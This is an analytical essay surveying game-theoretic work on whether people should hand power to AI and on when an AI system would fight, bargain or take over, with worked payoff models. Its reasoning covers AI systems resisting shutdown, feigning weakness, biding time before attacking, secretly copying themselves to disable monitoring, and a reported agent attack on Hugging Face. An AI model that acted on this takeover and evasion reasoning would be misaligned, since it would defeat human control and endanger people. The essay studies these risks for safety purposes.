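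People disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements and calls the original article's framing uncharitable, because everyone who uses an AI agent gives it some decisions to make. The remarks Axios collected mostly concern particular tasks, so they fit Amodei's distinction between tasks and government fairly well. The remark about distributing resources doesn't fit, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

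The distinction between automating tasks and handing over power is hard to maintain over time. If a government automated drafting laws, forecasting their cost and checking compliance, each for good reasons, its ministers might have little left to do except sign, even though they never decided to hand over power. Someone can sincerely oppose a handover and still help bring about gradual disempowerment.

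In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman go further and argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz is not persuaded that any company has a workable alternative to handover. The researcher Boaz Barak, for example, wants to keep people in control through monitoring and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. But that would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to impose one. Mowshowitz thinks every plan that avoids handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Marshall (2026) presents the argument to general readers in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, a *TIME* opinion essay that describes a point at which key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines.

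### Whether a permanent handover could be legitimate

Teslo asks how most of humanity would consent to handing decisions to AI systems. If a company let an AI system make its decisions, the owners would have consented, but if that system went on to run other people's lives, those people would not have consented, and for them it would be a takeover. A global referendum would be better, but a minority would be outvoted, and people born later could not vote.

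Democracies routinely bind people to laws they voted against or were born under, which is tolerable because those people can still try to change them. Germany's constitution forbids amendments to some of its basic principles, including democracy and human dignity, but those clauses protect later generations' ability to choose, and another article lets the German people adopt a new constitution altogether. An irrevocable handover of power to AI systems would take that ability away. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, so this reason can't justify letting them sell themselves into slavery and lose that freedom for good.

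The one serious argument for a permanent handover is that if people can switch off or redirect the AI system that governs them, a would-be dictator could rule everyone by seizing that control. But this risk is a reason to divide control among many people and institutions, as constitutions divide other powers. Giving it up entirely would protect people from a dictator but leave them no remedy if the system turned out to be misaligned. Alexander's version of the handover depends on people first satisfying themselves that the system is aligned, and Teslo doubts that they could ever know.

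Consent also means less when people choose under threat. If the alternative were extinction, accepting a permanent handover of power might be excusable, as signing a contract at gunpoint is, but few people would call such a contract fair. The essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* recommends ending the period of acute danger first and making no lasting decisions about the future until the time pressure has gone. On that view, people might lend power to an AI system to get through an emergency, provided they could take it back.

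To take back control from AI systems, people need the practical ability to manage without them as well as the legal right. A minister with the legal power to overrule an AI, for example, would struggle to use that power without staff able to check the AI's advice. If the law let people cancel a handover to AI every ten years, they could do so in practice only if enough of them could still run the power grid, the courts and the tax office without it.

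## When an AI system would fight rather than bargain

If people tried to take back control from a capable AI system, it might resist, and the two sides could then fight or make a deal. Fighting here means any use of force to settle the dispute, such as a cyberattack by the system or people cutting the power to its data centre. Both sides lose something by fighting, and most disputes between states end without it. Political scientists have long studied why some lead to fighting, and recent papers apply their models to humans and AI.

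### One system's choice

The simplest model leaves out deals altogether. Saklakov considers an AI system that earns a reward, r, in every step it runs. While it complies, there is a fixed chance in each step that people will shut it down for good. It can instead take over, which has a one-time cost and ends the risk of shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the two choices are worth:

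```
complying = r / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99)       ≈ 50.25r
takeover  = 0.99r / (1 − 0.99) − cost   = 99r − cost
```

Let r be the reward the system receives at each step. A system that complies values each step at 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of the one before. It loses 1% because it cares slightly less about later rewards and another 1% because it may no longer be running. Complying is therefore worth about 50.25r in total. Takeover removes the second loss and is worth 99r, rather than 100r, because the system receives no reward in the step in which it takes over. The system therefore does better by taking over if any further loss from doing so is less than 48.75r, or about 49 steps' worth of reward.

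Less patient systems have much less reason to fight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, takeover is worthwhile only if the system gives up less than 3.7 steps' worth of reward to achieve it. With a discount factor of 0.5, takeover isn't worthwhile even if the system gives up no reward and the chance of shutdown is 50%.

These figures depend on Saklakov's assumption that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it can fail, that failure yields nothing, and that the attempt itself uses up nothing. The chance of success times 99r must then exceed 50.25r, the value of complying, so the system needs at least a 51% chance of success. If the attempt uses up 10r whatever the result, the system needs at least a 61% chance. If people responded to a failed attempt by restricting the system, and this left it with half the value of complying, an attempt that used up nothing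 would be worthwhile at a 34% chance of success.

The result also depends on how likely people are to shut the system down if it complies:

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of complying | Chance of success that makes a free attempt worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100r | None is high enough |
| 0.1% | 91r | 92% |
| 1% | 50r | 51% |
| 10% | 9r | 9% |

A system that expects people to shut it down soon, even if it complies, has little to lose by risking a fight. If people shut down only systems that misbehave, complying is safe and the threat of shutdown works as a deterrent. In practice, companies also retire well-behaved models when better ones are ready.

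Saklakov's system takes over at once or never, because its chances don't improve with time. A system that is getting stronger can also wait and attack later. Suppose its chance of success is 40% now and will be 80% in ten steps. With the original 1% chance of shutdown, a free attempt now is worth about 40r and complying forever about 50r, but complying for ten steps and then attacking is worth about 74r. Good behaviour today may therefore only mean that the system is waiting. People can do this calculation too, which gives them a reason to act before the ten steps are over.

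### The range of possible deals

People could also offer the system better terms. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states don't always settle this way. However a war ends, both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. An explanation of war between rational opponents must therefore show why they could not reach a deal that both preferred, not just that each had something to gain from fighting.

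Suppose humans and an AI system dispute a pot of 100, which might be money, electricity or computing power. If they fight, the AI wins the whole pot with probability 0.4, and each side loses 10 in the fighting, whoever wins. The AI can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from war, and humans can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. These amounts are the disagreement point, which is what each side can expect if bargaining fails. Any deal that gives the AI between 30 and 50 is better than war for both. If the AI gets 40, for example, humans get 60, and each side has 10 more than it could expect from war.

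A deal is possible even if the AI doesn't care about people, because both sides lose something by fighting. The range of deals that both would prefer to war is exactly as wide as their combined losses from fighting. Fearon assumes only that there is a true probability of each side winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide whatever is in dispute.

The assumption that neither side prefers a gamble to a certain share is less safe for AI systems than for states. An AI system might be pursuing a project that needs at least 90 of the 100 units at stake. A share of 40 would be worth nothing to it, but a 40% chance of getting all 100 could be worth fighting for. A system whose goals are easy to satisfy might instead accept a small but certain share.

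Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly impossible to divide, because opponents can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Even a dispute over shutdown, which seems indivisible because a system is either on or off, could allow a compromise. People could run the system for fewer hours, or switch it off now and promise to restart a stored copy later. However, the system might not be able to count on that promise.

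In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and together are about as powerful as humanity. He argues that such systems and humans would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win, to face rapid shifts in power, and to lack the shared limits that stop wars from escalating.

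### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose the AI in the example thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, while humans still put its chance at 0.4. The AI now expects 60 from war and won't accept less, but humans won't give it more than 50. They cannot make a deal, even though at least one of their estimates is wrong.

Two sides that disagree about who would win a war could try to settle the disagreement by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that each side gains by misleading the other, so neither can simply be believed. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts. Japan could have proved them by revealing its war plan, but that would have made the plan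 less likely to work.

A mediator can't always prevent war. *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), explains that if both sides know each side's odds of winning and are unsure only how much the other wants to avoid fighting, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to strength, and both will accept. If strength is secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side has to receive more than a weak one, so a weak side will pretend to be strong unless doing so carries some risk of war.

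Goldstein gives many reasons why the strength of AI systems would be hard to judge. Scores on multiple-choice tests are a poor way to predict whether a system would win a war. There has never been a war between humans and AI, and one might be fought mainly over computer networks. Biological weapons don't harm software. Researchers don't fully understand how AI systems reach their decisions, and the systems may behave unexpectedly in new situations.

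Goldstein recognises that these reasons for uncertainty don't by themselves make the two sides disagree, since both could be equally unsure and agree that the odds are even. He therefore adds that humans and AI may interpret the same evidence differently, that both have reason to bluff, and that people may be overconfident. Someone who thinks AI systems will always be obedient tools will put the human chance of victory at 100% and see no need to offer them anything. Overconfidence seems the most serious of these problems, because more data about AI won't help people who have already decided that it can't be an opponent.

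AI systems may also want to mislead people by appearing weaker than they are. States usually gain by appearing strong, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows that an AI system gains by appearing weak if it expects people to halt it once it becomes dangerous. If they were misled this way, people would offer too little, or nothing, to a system that could fight.

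### When the balance of power is about to change

War can break out even when both sides agree on the odds of winning. The cause is then a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer to war fails because one side can't credibly promise to keep it.

Suppose the two sides have 100 to divide now and another 300 later, and that the AI's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.4 to 0.8 by then. Whoever wins a war now gets both amounts. Each side still loses 10 by fighting.

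- If they fight now, humans can expect 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230, and the AI 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150.
- If they wait, the AI will be able to expect 0.8 × 300 − 10 = 230 from a later war. It won't accept less, so humans will get at most 70 of the later pot. Even if they receive all of today's 100, they end up with at most 170.

Humans therefore attack now, even though a split of 240 for humans and 160 for the AI would leave both better off than war. The AI cannot credibly promise that split. Even if humans took all of today's pot, the AI would have to give them 140 of the later pot and keep 160, when it could get 230 by fighting.

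A preventive war is one that a side starts to stop its rival from growing stronger. Fearon points out that the declining side fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack. In the example, humans could end up with 170 or less without the AI ever attacking anyone.

Fearon's general version has the two sides dividing a pot of the same size in every period, with a single jump in power after the first. If δ is the discount factor, p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of victory before and after the jump, and c is the declining side's cost of war as a fraction of one period's pot, the declining side attacks when:

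```
δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²
```

Even a small jump in the rival's chances of winning can be enough to cause a war. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the declining side would lose the equivalent of one period's pot by fighting, it attacks when its rival's chances are set to rise from 40% to 46%. It does so because it would otherwise lose a little in every later period, and its rival can compensate it only in the first.

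Real leaders seldom fight only because they fear a rival's growing power. Germany's leaders feared Russia's growing army in 1914. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

By the same reasoning, a rising power has a motive to limit its own growth. If the AI could hold its later chance of winning to 60%, humans could get up to 230 by waiting, as much as from war. The AI would get 170, more than the 150 it could expect from war now, so it would benefit from giving up some future strength, for example by letting people control the supply of new chips. But people would have to be able to check that it had done so and couldn't secretly reverse it.

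Goldstein expects large shifts of power because AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, because some abilities appear suddenly, and because AI increasingly helps to build better AI. Sudden shifts are especially dangerous because they leave the two sides no time to adjust their deal, as they could if power shifted steadily. The evidence that abilities appear suddenly is disputed. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps appear only because tests give no credit for answers that are nearly right. The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is stronger, although faster progress doesn't have to be sudden.

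Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI system that agreed to have an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people who allowed it to improve itself. A partial compromise doesn't remove this problem, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. According to Fearon, the Finns refused partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press them for more. Both sides lost far more in the war that followed than the islands were worth.

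The worked example may overstate how attractive war is to humans, because it assumes they would still get the later pot of 300 after defeating the AI. If the pot would stay at 100 without this AI's work, war now is worth only 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to humans, and they could do better by waiting. So the case for a preventive attack is strongest when people could replace the AI with a safer system that would produce the same growth.

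### Keeping a war limited

Even enemies often observe limits, such as not using poison gas. They need to agree on where the limits are but may not be able to negotiate while fighting. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they rely on focal points, conspicuous boundaries that each side expects the other to notice. A coastline and the distinction between nuclear weapons and all others can both serve as focal points.

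Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If they choose differently, the side that chose limited war gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more likely than not to choose it too.

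Human armies can expect restraint from each other partly because both have something similar to lose. A government that spares enemy cities hopes that the enemy will spare its own. Goldstein doubts that AI systems would have civilians, cities or territory that people could spare in return. Their data centres may stand inside human cities, so a government might be unable to attack them without killing its own citizens. Human armies are weaker far from home, but distance might not protect anyone from an opponent that attacks through networks.

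This better explains how a war might escalate than why it would start, and it seems the weakest part of Goldstein's case. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states whose only problem was coordination would fail to reach the better outcome, since they could just talk. Today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including the laws of war, so they would recognise most of the limits that people do. They would also have things to lose, such as stored copies of their weights or the computers that run them, though they might have no reason to value these as much as people value their cities.

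### Who would strike first

Either side might also attack because it expects the other to attack at any moment. Such a pre-emptive war requires an advantage in striking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust a truce, and repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate next time. Peter Salib and Goldstein similarly describe the default relationship between humans and AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

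In the first example, with a single pot of 100, suppose that the AI's chance of winning is 55% if it strikes first but only 25% if humans do. After subtracting a war cost of 10 for each side, the AI can expect 45 from attacking first, and humans can expect 65. Together they would need 110 to leave each other alone, which is more than the pot. If the AI's chances were 45% and 35%, they would need only 90, so they could still make a deal that neither wanted to break. No such deal exists when the advantage of striking first (the difference between the AI's two chances of winning, multiplied by the pot) is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war.

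Both humans and AI might gain an advantage by striking first. People can switch off a system before it has copied itself, and a system that has secretly copied itself can disable their monitoring before they know there is a conflict. Fearon found little evidence that states have fought for this reason alone, since they had usually lived in peace for years with the same weapons. AI systems and the methods of controlling them change much faster than weapons do, so a long peace would be less reassuring.

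Fear can spread even when almost nobody wants a war. Baliga and Sjöström describe a "Hobbesian trap", in which a few parties would attack no matter what their opponent did. Others, who would prefer peace but would lose fairly little by fighting, attack in case their opponent is one of these. Parties that would lose more by fighting then have both groups to fear, so they attack too. Under some conditions everyone ends up attacking, even if the chance of meeting a truly aggressive opponent is close to zero. A large enough chance that the opponent would never attack first can prevent this. AI systems that reliably refused to attack would therefore help keep the peace, but only if people could tell which systems these were.

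Saklakov considers humans who must choose between trusting an AI system and shutting it down before it can attack. If takeover would benefit the system, people who know this will shut it down, and a system that expects them to will attack before they can. Saklakov concludes that peace is stable only if the system would lose by fighting. People may also attack an AI that would never have fought them, if they wrongly suspect it would.

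But this game leaves out deals, so it makes conflict look more inevitable than it is. People who face a system with a 60% chance of success could offer to cut its risk of shutdown from 1% per step to 0.1%. A free attempt would then need a 92% chance of success, according to the earlier table, so the system would no longer gain by trying. The offer works only if the system can believe it. A company's next chief executive or a new government might resume the shutdowns, so the commitment problem applies to people as well as to AI.

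A human first strike would look like war only if the system could resist it. OpenAI's agents, for example, couldn't prevent the company from stopping them in July 2026. Acting early avoids a fight, though people lose the use of the system. In the example with two pots, attacking is better for humans only while the AI's present chance of winning is below 55%. Above that, even the poor terms they would get by waiting can be better than war. People who delayed until the danger was obvious might therefore find that attacking no longer made sense.

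### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement about who would win a conflict, Goldstein proposes better tests of abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and designing AI systems to analyse evidence much as people do. To limit shifts in power, he would slow the growth of AI capabilities and prevent AI systems from improving AI systems.

His less conventional proposals for creating focal points include giving AI systems separate civilian and military roles, physical bodies, or even their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could have limits. He takes from the physicist Leo Szilard the idea of publishing price lists that match each human city to a computing cluster, so that both sides know what they would lose by attacking. He would also use trade to make peace more valuable, and let AI systems take part in democratic government,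 because democracies rarely fight each other.

Some of these remedies would make other causes of war worse. Better tests help two sides agree on their current odds of winning, but they might also show people that an AI system was about to become much stronger, which is when a preventive attack makes sense in Fearon's model. Testing therefore works best together with limits on how much stronger AI systems can become. A territory for AI might provide a border, but granting it would be another deal that shifts power, because AI systems could build power stations and data centres there, out of people's reach. Goldstein also suggests building AI systems with very different designs so that they would find it hard to combine against people. But some of those systems would presumably reason less like people, which would make it harder to agree with them about who would win.

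Capping growth most directly addresses the commitment problem, but it requires an agreement among people first. If one company slowed down alone, it would soon be negotiating with its own systems while a competitor built stronger ones.

### Two sides of similar strength

All these models treat humans as one party, but humans are divided. The company that owns an AI system loses revenue if it shuts the system down, while most of the danger falls on everyone else. The company may therefore wait when humanity as a whole would be better off shutting the system down. Fearon sets aside a similar problem among states, where leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Human divisions would also make deals harder to keep, since an AI system that made peace with one government could still face an attack by another.

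People may go to war with each other over AI before they fight an AI system. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts Fearon's work to a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI. A rival that fears for its sovereignty may attack first, so the leading state tries to show that it would not abuse its power. Such a war could break out even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted.

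AI systems would also have to act together. Goldstein thinks they could learn to do so gradually, first by striking against companies that use their labour, then by pooling money, protecting each other and collecting taxes. They wouldn't need a state to fight, because most wars are civil wars, and a loosely organised group could fight as guerrillas. The attack on Hugging Face showed that copies of one model can coordinate quickly, but not that different companies' models would share a war aim. A divided group is weaker but also harder to make peace with, because no member can promise what the others will do.

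Fearon and Goldstein both assume rational opponents, so they leave out wars that start by mistake. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they had a false belief about how OpenAI would score their test. No offer from OpenAI would have helped while the company didn't know what the agents believed.

Goldstein also limits his argument to what he calls a wide "middle" of AI capabilities, in which neither side is much stronger. Below it, people can switch a system off. How long systems stay in this middle depends on how fast AI improves. If they passed through it in a few months, there would be little time to negotiate, and the expected shift in power would be at its largest.

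If an AI system were very likely to win a war, bargaining might still prevent one without doing people much good. Suppose the AI would win the pot of 100 with probability 0.99 and lose only 1 by fighting. It could expect 98 from a war, so people could keep at most 2 in any deal it would accept. They would probably take the deal, since their expected losses from a war would be greater than their expected winnings. Mohseni argues more generally that a peaceful bargain can leave humans worse off than they were before AI existed.

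## Whether trade, law or restraint could keep the peace

Models of war usually have two sides divide a prize once. People and AI systems could instead trade for years, and a side that destroyed the other would lose everything it might have gained from later trade. The prospect of that loss could keep the peace even if the AI systems don't care about people, as long as they gain enough from trading with people. The main dispute is over how long AI systems would continue to gain enough.

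### Contracts instead of a truce

Under present law an AI system is property. Its owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts will back the owner if it resists. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this creates a prisoner's dilemma between people and capable, misaligned systems. Counting shutdown and retraining as attacks, they illustrate the choice with these payoffs:

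| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the AI does, humans get more by attacking. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AI leaves them alone, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks. The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which assumes that attacking is much better than having to defend. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to delete it.

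One possible remedy is a right not to be deleted. *AI welfare vs AI rights* compares such protection to laws against child abuse, which shield children without giving them autonomy. Salib and Goldstein find that this right would keep the peace only in narrow circumstances. Suppose people could gain 5,000 by exploiting the AI, but the law makes them give 1,500 of that to the AI. The AI does better by obeying than by going to war, which would get it 1,000. People keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if exploiting the AI were worth only 3,999, no transfer would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would then keep less than 3,000. People would also profit from later breaking their promise to protect the AI, so the AI would have good reason to doubt it.

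A contract not to fight would not keep the peace either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Courts can enforce small deals, though. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, each will have earned more than 5,000 after 1,667 deals, which is more than either could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the right to make contracts. They would also give them property rights, since otherwise an owner could confiscate whatever a system earned, and the right to sue for damage, since otherwise people could get better terms by threatening to destroy the system. Corporations already have all of these rights, and granting them did not require deciding whether corporations are conscious.

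The figure of 1,667 deals leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more deals, but this is true only for very patient traders. With a discount factor of 0.99 per deal, an endless series of deals is worth only 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300, and it is worth more than 5,000 only if the factor is above 0.9994. The factor is higher when deals are more frequent, because less time passes between them. To a system that values next year at 95% of this year, one deal a day is worth about 21,000 in total, while one a month is worth about 700.

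Fear can cause a war even when trade is worth more than attacking. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does, but attacking is still the best response to an attack. If endless trade is worth 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other won't attack before cooperating is its better choice. At 6,000 it has to be 50% sure, and at 10,000 only 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while people could still dominate AI systems without risk. Giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice, so it would be better evidence of people's intentions than a promise.

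There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies could remain useful to each other indefinitely, whereas AI systems might stop needing people.

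### Systems that need nothing from people

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power, the same middle range as in Goldstein's account of war. They exclude stronger systems, which may "simply not need anything from humans", and giving rights to such a system would not change how it behaved.

But rights could help a moderate system become one of these. It could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence, and attack once it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein answer that a moderate system without rights would attack anyway, so rights can at worst delay the war. They admit that people might have won the earlier war and would have no hope of winning the later one. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, make them keep records for regulators, and deny them any right to privacy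 or to copy themselves freely. Fines could enforce these duties, because the systems would own property that could be taken from them.

This answer depends on Salib and Goldstein's claim that war is nearly certain without rights for AI systems, which follows from the payoffs they chose. If people could contain a system for another five years without fighting it, letting it earn money during those years would add to the danger. Salib and Goldstein would say that such a system is weak and that its rights hardly matter. But systems don't stay weak, and money would help them grow stronger.

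People could also make war more damaging for an AI system. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI systems took over. Most ordinary computing uses other hardware, so people would lose much less than the AI. However, a system that knew about the mechanism would have a strong reason to disable it first.

### Why a superintelligence might hold back

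The economist Henry Thompson considers the kind of system that Salib and Goldstein exclude, a superintelligence that puts no weight on human welfare and is too strong for any government to punish. In his example, it wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson starts with a case where people can still punish theft. The superintelligence then buys the zinc, provided that punishing theft would be less harmful to people than letting it pass, since otherwise they would have no reason to carry out the threat. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

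People who can't punish a superintelligence for stealing from them may still be able to leave. Suppose several equally strong superintelligences each control a territory, and people can move some of their production to a rival that steals less. Each superintelligence may then earn more in the long run by taking a little from people who stay than by taking everything and driving them away. This works only if the rivals compete. Copies of a single model might agree on how much to take, and people would then gain nothing by moving.

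A superintelligence without rivals has a different reason to hold back, which is that people who lose everything they make will stop making it. Thompson takes this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure dictator taxes his subjects instead of plundering them. Suppose that seizing everything yields S now and s in every later period, while taxing yields T in every period. If δ is the discount factor, the superintelligence taxes when:

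```
δ(S − s) ≥ S − T
```

If seizing everything yields 100 once and 10 a period after that, and taxing yields 40 a period, then taxing is worth at least as much as seizing when the discount factor δ is at least about 0.67. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing 190. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan.

The result changes if the superintelligence can make good use of what it seizes. Suppose it clears people off their land, uses the land and energy itself, and earns 50 a period from them instead of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, seizing is now worth 550 and taxing still 400. Taxing never wins, however patient the superintelligence is:

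| Income per period after seizing everything | Discount factor at which taxing wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 or more |
| 30 | 0.86 or more |
| 39 | 0.98 or more |
| 50 | None |

In the last row, more patience is worse for people because it raises the gain from seizing everything, from 150 at a discount factor of 0.9 to 1,050 at 0.99. Thompson avoids this case by assuming that taxes always yield more per period than the superintelligence could get after seizing everything. That assumption is plausible if the superintelligence wants what people make, but much less plausible if it wants the land and energy they use.

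Thompson also warns against designing AI systems to care only about the short term, which other researchers have proposed as a safety measure. In Saklakov's model, impatience makes a system less likely to accept the losses involved in seizing power. Thompson's warning applies to a system that already has power, which impatience makes more likely to plunder. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, seizing everything is worth 110 and taxing is worth 80, even if seizing yields only 10 a period afterwards.

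In Thompson's bleakest case, a superintelligence has only one chance to steal and no interest in what happens to people later. People could then produce just enough to live on, leaving little to steal, and offer to produce more if it paid in advance. Thompson bases this on a study of trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. If buying zinc is worth 40 to the superintelligence when the zinc arrives, and ignoring people is worth 30, it pays in advance if its discount factor for the wait is at least 0.75. Otherwise it leaves them alone in poverty. The model does not include forced labor, but Thompson discusses slavery separately and argues that a patient owner would give workers food, healthcare and education if these raised their output.

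A self-sufficient superintelligence might have no interest in zinc or people but still harm people, for example by polluting. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could offer a system that needs nothing from them, or why it wouldn't take the payment and keep polluting.

### Peace on worse terms

Salib and Goldstein want to prevent war, and Thompson asks when people could avoid losing everything. Mohseni applies a stricter test, which is whether people would be better off than they were before AI. Mohseni's paper answers Salib and Goldstein directly and doesn't discuss Thompson, although its argument applies to both. It uses three quantities:

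- Independence is the fraction of its productivity that an AI system keeps if people stop supplying labour, institutions and infrastructure. It is 0 if the system can produce nothing without them and 1 if it doesn't need them at all.
- Human leverage is what the AI would lose without people's help, plus the damage they could do to it if bargaining failed. Both count as fractions of what the AI could produce with all resources and full human support.
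- Alignment is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human welfare, with the rest going to its own goal. Required alignment is the lowest weight at which both sides end up better off than they would be without each other.

Suppose first that the AI gives no weight to human welfare and people can't damage it. Let θ be its independence, h the share of all resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI, and w the share that keeps them able to work. A deal that benefits both sides exists only if:

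```
1 − θ > h   and   1 − θ > w
```

The AI won't give people more than their help is worth to it. If people need a tenth of resources to live as before, and the AI could produce 80% of its maximum with all the resources but no human help, it gains by giving them that tenth in return for their help, because it can then produce 90%. If it could produce 95% alone, it would do better not to trade. A system ten times as capable would produce ten times as much in both cases, so greater capability by itself doesn't change whether trade is worthwhile. In practice, though, more capable systems are likely to need people less.

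Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose people need a tenth of all resources to live as well as before, but a twentieth is enough to keep them working. An AI that bargains hard can offer only the twentieth, and people will accept if they would have even less without a deal. They might have less because an AI that didn't cooperate with them could still take land, energy and materials, or outbid them for these. In one of Mohseni's examples, people need a third of all resources, and the AI's bargaining power and independence grow together. A good deal remains possible until the AI is about two-thirds independent, but people stop getting one when it is only about one-third independent.

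People's ability to do damage can replace some of the leverage they lose. If they need 10% of resources and could destroy 15% of what a fully independent AI might produce, the AI would rather leave them the 10% than fight. A dead hand could provide this leverage. But if the AI's potential output grew tenfold and the damage people could do stayed the same, that damage would be only 1.5% of output and would no longer protect them, so the threat would have to grow with the AI. Mohseni doesn't count this arrangement as mutually beneficial, because the AI would do better without people.

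### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI system is fully independent and people can't harm it, they can be better off than before AI only if it gives some weight to their welfare. Mohseni measures welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, on which life before AI scores about 0.63. Capability, κ, is how much the AI achieves of its own goal with all resources. Giving people the share h costs it κh of that goal and gains 0.63 of human welfare, so the required alignment, α, is at least:

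```
α ≥ κh / (κh + 0.63)
```

If people need a tenth of resources, required alignment is at least 0.94 at a capability of 100 and at least 0.99 at 1,000. A more capable system gives up more of its own goal for each acre it leaves to people, so it has to care more about them to leave them the same amount of land. The exact values depend on the units used to measure the AI's goal, so no one could test a real system for an alignment of 0.94, but required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever the units.

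This result depends on the AI always having a use for more resources, and on how much AI raises human productivity. If human productivity grows as fast as capability, people need ever fewer resources to live as well as before. When capability rises from 100 to 1,000, for example, people's share of resources can fall from a tenth to a hundredth, and the minimum alignment required stays at 0.94 instead of rising toward 1. Mohseni accepts this but points out that people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. An AI whose goal was easy to satisfy would also need less alignment, because it would give up little by sharing.

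### Promises, tests and copies

A stable arrangement is hard to reach because AI systems change while people negotiate with them. People may stop a system from becoming more capable because it can't credibly promise to treat them well later. This is a version of the commitment problem in Fearon's model of war. Mohseni works through an example in which capability rises from 2 to 100 unless people stop it after the first period. With no alignment, people stop the AI in 65% of possible futures even though some deal would have left both sides better off. At an alignment of 0.8 this happens in 86%, and it doesn't disappear until alignment reaches about 0.995. Moderate alignment makes the problem worse because people get a better deal at the start and have more to lose.

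A binding promise would solve this if something could hold the AI to it. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own powers so that their subjects would invest more, and thinks a superintelligence might commit to a fixed tax rate for the same reason. Mohseni worries that the AI may later outwit whatever enforces the promise, and that the terms will depend on which side is stronger when the two make the deal. People should therefore negotiate while they can still stop the AI from advancing.

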